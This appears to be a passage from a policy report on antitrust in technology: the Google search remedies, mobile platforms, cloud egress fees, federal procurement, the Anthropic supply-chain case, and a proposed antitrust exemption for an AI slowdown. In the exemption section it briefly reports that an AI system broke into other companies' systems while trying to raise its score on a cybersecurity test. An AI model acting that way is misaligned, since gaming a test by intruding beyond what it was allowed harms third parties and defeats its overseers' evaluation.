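Those who want a stronger remedy focus on Google's payments to be the default search engine. The states told the appeals court that without a ban on these payments, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Eight economists, lawyers and technologists, including Fiona Scott Morton and Amelia Fletcher, similarly object in the *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026) that Google may keep making the payments that helped entrench its monopoly, as the Knight-Georgetown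 Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief* explains. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) also calls for an end to payments for defaults.

The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, also wanted a break-up. Its director, Nidhi Hegde, compared Mehta's ruling to sentencing a bank robber to write a thank-you note for the loot.

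A payment ban would stop Google from outbidding everyone else each year. But if Apple kept Google as the default anyway, as Levine thinks it might, Google would have the same traffic and save about $20 billion. A ban would also not affect Chrome, where Google is the default without having to pay. This is the best argument for making Google sell Chrome, which Levine opposes. In the Bing study's estimates, all of the gain from changing defaults comes from Chrome users, whose default Google controls because it owns the browser. Levine's article does not address this point. A court could, however, require a delayed choice screen in Chrome without forcing a sale.

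The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, thinks Mehta has already gone too far. Its *WLF Asks DC Circuit to Reject Decree That Exceeds the Equitable Bounds* (2026) objects that forced sharing has no causal connection to the violation and "invites rent-seeking lawsuits by rivals". In a summary of its brief, the group adds that the order reaches AI markets on which the court never ruled and keeps judges supervising Google for years. Scholars at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which is also skeptical of antitrust intervention, argue that if a company must share what it builds, it has less reason to build it, and its rivals have less reason to build their own.

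Levine responds that illegal contracts helped Google build its index, so sharing the index undoes part of the harm. This is only partly convincing because, by his own account, Google also spent hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure, and nobody can say exactly how much of its lead came from the contracts. The Justice Department relies heavily on a 2004 decision in the Microsoft case, in which the same appeals court upheld an order requiring Microsoft to disclose technical information to rivals. If the judges follow that decision, the government will not need to trace every part of Google's advantage to an illegal contract.

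### Smartphones and the mobile trilemma

Levine and Luke Hogg apply similar ideas to phones. Apple and Google control almost all mobile operating systems in the United States, and both sell apps and services that compete with outside developers'. In *The Mobile Trilemma*, Levine and Hogg (2026) argue that a phone has to balance privacy, security and integration, meaning how smoothly apps and devices work together.

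*Introducing the Mobile Trilemma* (Levine, 2026) adapts its idea from macroeconomics, where a country cannot have a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent monetary policy all at once. In the looser mobile version, improving one of the three goals often harms the others, but good design can sometimes avoid this. For example, iPhones and Android phones let a user share a single photo with an app, so the app can do its job while the rest of the library stays private.

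The authors worry that a platform owner will use privacy or security as an excuse to hold back competitors. They support more intervention for some parts of the phone than for others.

Levine and Hogg are most confident about browser engines. Apple requires every iPhone browser to use its WebKit engine, so Chrome or Firefox on an iPhone is largely Safari with a different design. They would have Apple allow other engines that meet security standards. Levine points out that the European Union made Apple do this and that security did not noticeably suffer. This is weak evidence because by late 2025 no major browser maker had released an iPhone browser with its own engine in the EU.

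Levine and Hogg are more cautious about app stores. Android lets people install apps from outside Google's store, but Android phones also encounter more malware than iPhones. Allowing outside apps did not guarantee competition either, as a jury found that Google had illegally protected its store's monopoly through contracts and technical restrictions. An appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025. Levine and Hogg want basic safety checks for every app, wherever it comes from, a choice of payment systems with some consumer protection, and security rules that apply to Apple's and Google's own apps as well as everyone else's.

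The hardest cases involve the APIs that let apps use a phone's hardware and data. A rival smartwatch needs some of the same connections as an Apple Watch, but unlimited access could expose private messages or health records. Levine and Hogg propose "bounded openness", under which rivals get the functions they need but not unlimited data. Apps would need the user's permission, get as little access as possible and face stricter rules for payments and background sensors.

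Apple could always claim that a watch maker had asked for too much, and Levine does not say which agency, court or law would determine whether a security restriction is genuine or an excuse.

### Standing rules and the FTC

Levine had already opposed giving that kind of job to the FTC. In *Don't Make the FTC the Digital Regulator* (RealClearMarkets, 2024), he criticized the American Privacy Rights Act. The bill, which never passed, would have let the agency write rules in four areas and issue guidance in nine more. Levine argued that this would take staff away from enforcing existing law and let officials shape products before anyone had shown harm. He cited the children's privacy law, writing that its compliance costs led companies to make fewer products for children and that it failed to protect children's data.

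Part of his complaint was about Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, and no longer applies. The rest is harder to reconcile with his proposal for Google, because a technical committee that decides who may use Google's index, and on what terms, does some of a regulator's work. But the committee's powers expire, and it oversees only Google, which a court found had illegally monopolized, whereas the FTC's rules would have applied indefinitely to many companies that had broken no law.

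Europe has gone much further in the direction Levine dislikes. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 imposes duties on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, without requiring proof of monopolization. In *Continent of Contradictions*, Bulla (2026) says she thinks the EU ignored three limits in the DMA and related laws. Companies cannot carry out duties that are technically or legally impossible. Rules made without market evidence may hurt the people they are meant to help. Governments that protect free speech have to give up some control over misleading or objectionable content.

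The European Commission disagrees. Its first official review, in April 2026, called the DMA "fit for purpose", according to the Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian research institute. Under the DMA, Firefox has gained 6 million users in the EU, but Google has kept about 90 percent of search, according to PPC Land's *DMA gains Firefox 6 million EU users but leaves Google 90% dominant* (2026). Google's continued high share is what one would expect from the Bing experiment, because a choice screen does not give people experience of the alternatives.

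Levine views Europe's approach somewhat more favorably than Bulla does. He agrees with it on browser engines, and he also approves of the Commission's 2024 agreement with Apple to open the iPhone's tap-to-pay chip to other companies. That agreement came from an ordinary competition case against Apple, not from the DMA, so it fits his preference for case-by-case enforcement over standing rules.

### Hogg on the Amazon suit

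FAI's authors don't support every antitrust case either. When the FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, Hogg attacked the suit in *Lina Khan Concocts Market Definitions That Defy Reason* (2023). A company's market share depends on which competitors the market includes. The FTC says Amazon dominates a market of "online superstores", which leaves out physical shops and websites that sell only one kind of product. Hogg thought the agency had defined this market to fit a conclusion it had already reached. He compared the suit with the agency's case against Facebook, which relied on a market for "personal social networking services".

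Hogg's doubts about the Facebook case look more justified now that the FTC has lost it. But narrow market definitions are sometimes accurate. Mehta accepted a market for general search that excludes shopping searches on Amazon, and Levine agreed that Amazon and Spotify are not substitutes for Google. The Amazon case, which has not yet gone to trial, depends on whether enough shoppers would go to a physical shop or a specialist website if Amazon raised its prices or made its service worse.

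## Cloud computing and frontier AI: where FAI authors see concentration

FAI's authors write about two kinds of concentration. Market concentration means that a few companies make most of the sales in a market. Concentration of power means that a company or a government has too much control over other people. Either can exist without the other. A federal agency could buy records on millions of Americans from dozens of competing data brokers and search them with an AI model from any of several competing labs. The agency would have a great deal of power even though no seller had a monopoly, and antitrust law would not restrain it. A company that dominates the market for dental scheduling software may overcharge dentists without threatening anyone's liberty, and antitrust law might help those dentists.

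### How concentrated the markets are

Amazon has 29 percent of cloud computing revenue, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent, according to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, a winter 2026 article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group. These shares add up to 62 percent, slightly less than the two-thirds he gives as the total. The three largest American airlines have a similar share of their market, 63 percent, while the three largest fixed broadband providers have 68 percent and the three largest commercial banks 35 percent, according to Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025).

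Frontier AI has more companies competing at the top. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now". He pointed to "at least five frontier AI labs" whose models keep overtaking each other, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation also counted five leading American labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) in mid-2026, when it welcomed the spread of voluntary government testing to all of them.

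These labs are less independent of each other than one would expect from their number, because four of the five either belong to a hyperscaler or have one as a major investor. Google and Microsoft are hyperscalers themselves. According to Ramzanali, Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest investors, and all three hyperscalers have large investments in Anthropic. A lab can therefore compete hard on model quality and still depend on a rival for computing power.

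Gail Slater, then the assistant attorney general for antitrust, was more watchful than Baasch when she discussed AI in 2025. Godoy reported for Reuters that Slater considered every layer of the industry a legitimate subject for antitrust inquiry, especially where a company cuts rivals off from "key inputs and distribution channels".

### Egress fees

Cloud providers usually let customers upload data for free but charge an egress fee to move it to another provider or the customer's own servers. The UK's competition authority concluded in 2025 that these fees discourage switching. FAI's Technology and Statecraft team, which Levine directs, thinks regulators exaggerate the problem. Its paper *In Defense of Egress Fees* (2026) concedes that hyperscalers charge several times as much as smaller providers but calls the alarm "a mountain out of a molehill".

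The team considers three other problems more serious. Cloud services from different companies often do not work together. Hyperscalers can use their strength in one market to win customers in another. Customers also pay inflated license fees to run a company's software on a competitor's cloud. For example, a business might pay more to use Microsoft's programs on Amazon's servers than on Microsoft's own.

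As a rough test of this view, suppose an American company moves one petabyte (1,000 terabytes) out of Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a single month. The table estimates the cost from AWS's long-standing US list prices for sending data over the internet, ignoring a small free allowance.

| Illustrative calculation: data moved | Price per gigabyte | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 terabytes | $0.09 | $900 |
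| Next 40 terabytes | $0.085 | $3,400 |
| Next 100 terabytes | $0.07 | $7,000 |
| Remaining 850 terabytes | $0.05 | $42,500 |
| Total: 1,000 terabytes | | $53,800 |

That is roughly what the company would pay to store the same data for two and a half months at AWS's standard rates, and probably less than a year's pay for one of the engineers who would have to adapt the company's software. Ramzanali points out that the providers sell many similar products but use different interfaces, programming languages and tools. So the FAI team seems right that the fee is not the main obstacle to a one-time move.

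A departing customer may not have to pay the egress fee. Google announced in January 2024 that it would waive the fee for customers moving all their data elsewhere, and AWS followed. ITPro's *AWS and Google lead by example with data transfer policies* credited the EU's Data Act, a law meant to make changing cloud providers easier. AWSInsider (2025) was more skeptical, since no law had required AWS's program. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the Data Act will ban switching charges, including egress fees, from January 12, 2027. The FAI team singles out this law for criticism.

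The waivers and the coming ban apply to customers who are leaving a provider, but a company that stores its data with one provider and processes it with another moves data continually. If it sent a petabyte out of AWS every month at the prices above, it would pay nearly $650,000 a year, though a customer of that size could probably negotiate a discount. The fees make it expensive to use two providers together, which is the kind of interoperability the FAI team wants. Better technical standards would not remove that expense, so for these customers egress fees are part of the interoperability problem and not a distraction from it.

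Ramzanali wants Congress to require both free data transfers and open standards. He shares the FAI team's concern about the hyperscalers' advantages across markets, but would go much further and make Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses. A company that rents computers to AI developers while selling its own AI has a reason to favor itself, and a sale would remove that reason. He cites earlier laws that separated railroads from coal mines and banks from other commerce.

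Ramzanali also proposes neutrality rules that would require cloud providers to serve all customers on reasonable terms and treat them equally. The rules would ban egress fees, the bundling of unrelated products, and discounts for customers who commit to spending a set amount. These discounts tie customers to one provider, but they also lower bills, and he doesn't estimate what customers would lose without them in his article. Ramzanali's plan would apply to the whole industry without a court first finding that anyone had broken the law, unlike the remedy Levine supported for Google Search.

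The Open Markets Institute (OMI), an anti-monopoly group, has asked the EU for a similar ban on egress fees and anticompetitive bundling, and for mandatory interoperability. The European Commission has also considered regulating cloud providers under the Digital Markets Act. CSIS's *Brussels vs. Brussels* objects that the Act's numerical thresholds suit consumer platforms better than companies that mostly sell to other businesses.

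FAI's team takes a position between Baasch's and OMI's. Baasch was discussing AI and saw no concentration problem there, whereas the team thinks hyperscalers have worrying advantages in the cloud. The team agrees with OMI that poor interoperability is a serious issue but rejects one of OMI's main remedies.

### Federal software contracts

Hogg has been harsher about large software companies as government contractors. He wrote an article for The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, with Evan Swarztrauber, a former adviser at the Federal Communications Commission. They complained that the government spends $100 billion a year on information technology with little to show for it. They called this "a masterclass in institutional capture" and argued that federal purchasing serves software companies at the expense of taxpayers and federal workers. The Technology and Statecraft team also wrote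 about cloud procurement in early 2026 on its Substack, The Ansible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

Lock-in affects agencies much as it affects private companies. Once a department has trained its staff on one company's products and stored its files in that company's formats, switching becomes costly and the supplier can charge more. GAO, the government's auditor, found related problems in *Cloud Computing* (2026). Federal purchasing rules contained outdated definitions, and agencies lacked guidance on using several cloud vendors together. GAO recommended that Congress consider updating the rules.

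NetChoice's *Federal Government Could Save $3 Billion Annually by Increasing Competition* summarizes a report by Michael Garland, a procurement lawyer, who puts federal spending on commercial software at nearly $20 billion a year. The possible savings of $3 billion would be about 3 percent of Hogg and Swarztrauber's $100 billion figure, which covers all information technology.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, also has members with an interest in the outcome. Google and Amazon have worked through it and similar groups to loosen Microsoft's hold on federal software, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Amazon Work to Dethrone Microsoft on Federal Contracts* (2025). More competition for these contracts could save money but still leave most of the business with the three hyperscalers, all of which fund FAI.

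The government can change how it buys software without writing new rules for private markets, but officials can also use contracts to impose policies on suppliers. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's largest commercial marketplace, proposed new terms for every agency that buys AI there. Levine, Hogg, Hwang, Hammond and two colleagues objected that the GSA was trying to solve too many problems with one clause, which would apply regardless of how an agency used the AI or how risky that use was. Dean Ball argued in separate comments that the clause would undermine the administration's own AI goals.

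### Frontier Legal Defense and the Anthropic case

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) started its legal project, Frontier Legal Defense, on June 29, 2026. *FAI Launches Frontier Legal Defense Program* (2026) lists the project's targets as "the concentration of power, incumbent rent-seeking, and government overreach in AI". Rent-seeking means profiting from favorable rules instead of better products, as an established lab would if it lobbied for a license that only the largest companies can afford. Tim Hwang, who leads the project, was previously general counsel of the AI company Inflection and Google's first global policy lead for AI.

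These aims can conflict. Breaking up a dominant lab in court could reduce corporate power, but it would give judges and officials more say over how the AI industry works. In its next quarterly letter, the Foundation for American Innovation described the project as a defense against government overreach and "novel legal threats", and did not mention corporate power. Its *Frontier Legal Defense* page listed no cases as of August 2026, so it did not show how the project would balance its aims in practice.

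Hwang and Sam Roland had filed their brief for Anthropic a few months before the launch. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Hwang and Roland supported Anthropic's emergency request to suspend the government's action. They based their argument on the process Congress had laid down, so it would protect any American company, whatever its policy on military use. The case also matters for competition because excluding a leading lab can leave the government with fewer suppliers.

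Courts have since reached different conclusions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Other labs that update their models after selling access to them have much the same ability, so the reasoning could affect Anthropic's competitors.

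In a 2026 article for FAI, Blaine Dillingham called the Government Surveillance Reform Act "A Practical Lever for Avoiding AI Power Concentration". The 2023 version of the bill would have required agencies to get a warrant before searching foreign-intelligence databases for Americans' communications, and restricted their purchases of personal data from brokers. AI makes such limits more important because a model can examine far more messages than human analysts could read. The limits would apply whichever lab supplied the model, so they address a kind of government power that more competition between labs would not reduce.

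Copyright is more closely connected to market concentration. If labs had to license everything they train on, Google could afford the cost more easily than a start-up. But if no license is required, large companies may profit from writers' and artists' work without paying for it. Hogg discussed copyright in *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*, an early 2026 article for Tech Policy Press. Dillingham and Hammond's objections to Senator Blackburn's draft bill raise the same issue.

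### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

In 2026 AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The main obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Even if the labs' motive was safety, an agreement to delay new AI models could leave buyers with fewer choices and the labs with less reason to improve, just as an agreement between car makers to delay new cars would.

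The case for an exemption starts from a problem that no lab can solve alone. Suppose two labs both believe that their next model would be too dangerous to train without better safeguards. If one stops, the other can take its customers and may still train a dangerous model. Both would be better off stopping together, but each must trust the other to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that concern grew after an AI system broke into other companies' systems while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had made the company pause its own model training.

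Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a July statement asking the government to help build tools for slowing AI development. In September Amodei published his own plan for a slowdown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when Anthropic is ahead and preparing to go public.

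The Trump administration called the exemption request "moat-digging", an attempt by leading companies to protect themselves from competitors. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the request as "a ruse".

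A voluntary slowdown would not protect the leaders by itself, since labs outside the agreement could catch up. The accusation that it protects them is more plausible if the leaders also obtain regulations that hold back everyone else. An exemption limited to agreements that officials approve and supervise would reduce this danger, but it would give those officials considerable power over the labs.

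A senior American enforcement official said in September that they needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried earlier in the year to include a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill.

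FAI's quarterly letters and its launch statement for Frontier Legal Defense predate the autumn dispute and contain no statement by an FAI author on the exemption request. The group's other work on competition is not a reliable guide to what its authors would say about the request.

Several lawyers think the labs can already cooperate on safety. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that policymakers have the tools to ease labs' fears of liability, and Miller thinks in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that there is more room for joint work than the debate suggests. A coordinated pause is harder to defend than sharing test results, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

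The unnamed antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, mostly opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Labs that agreed to stop competing on new models would have to explain why their case was different.

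Some of the experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. These letters do not stop private lawsuits. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Labs that agreed to pause could still face similar claims even with the department's approval, unless Congress changed the law.
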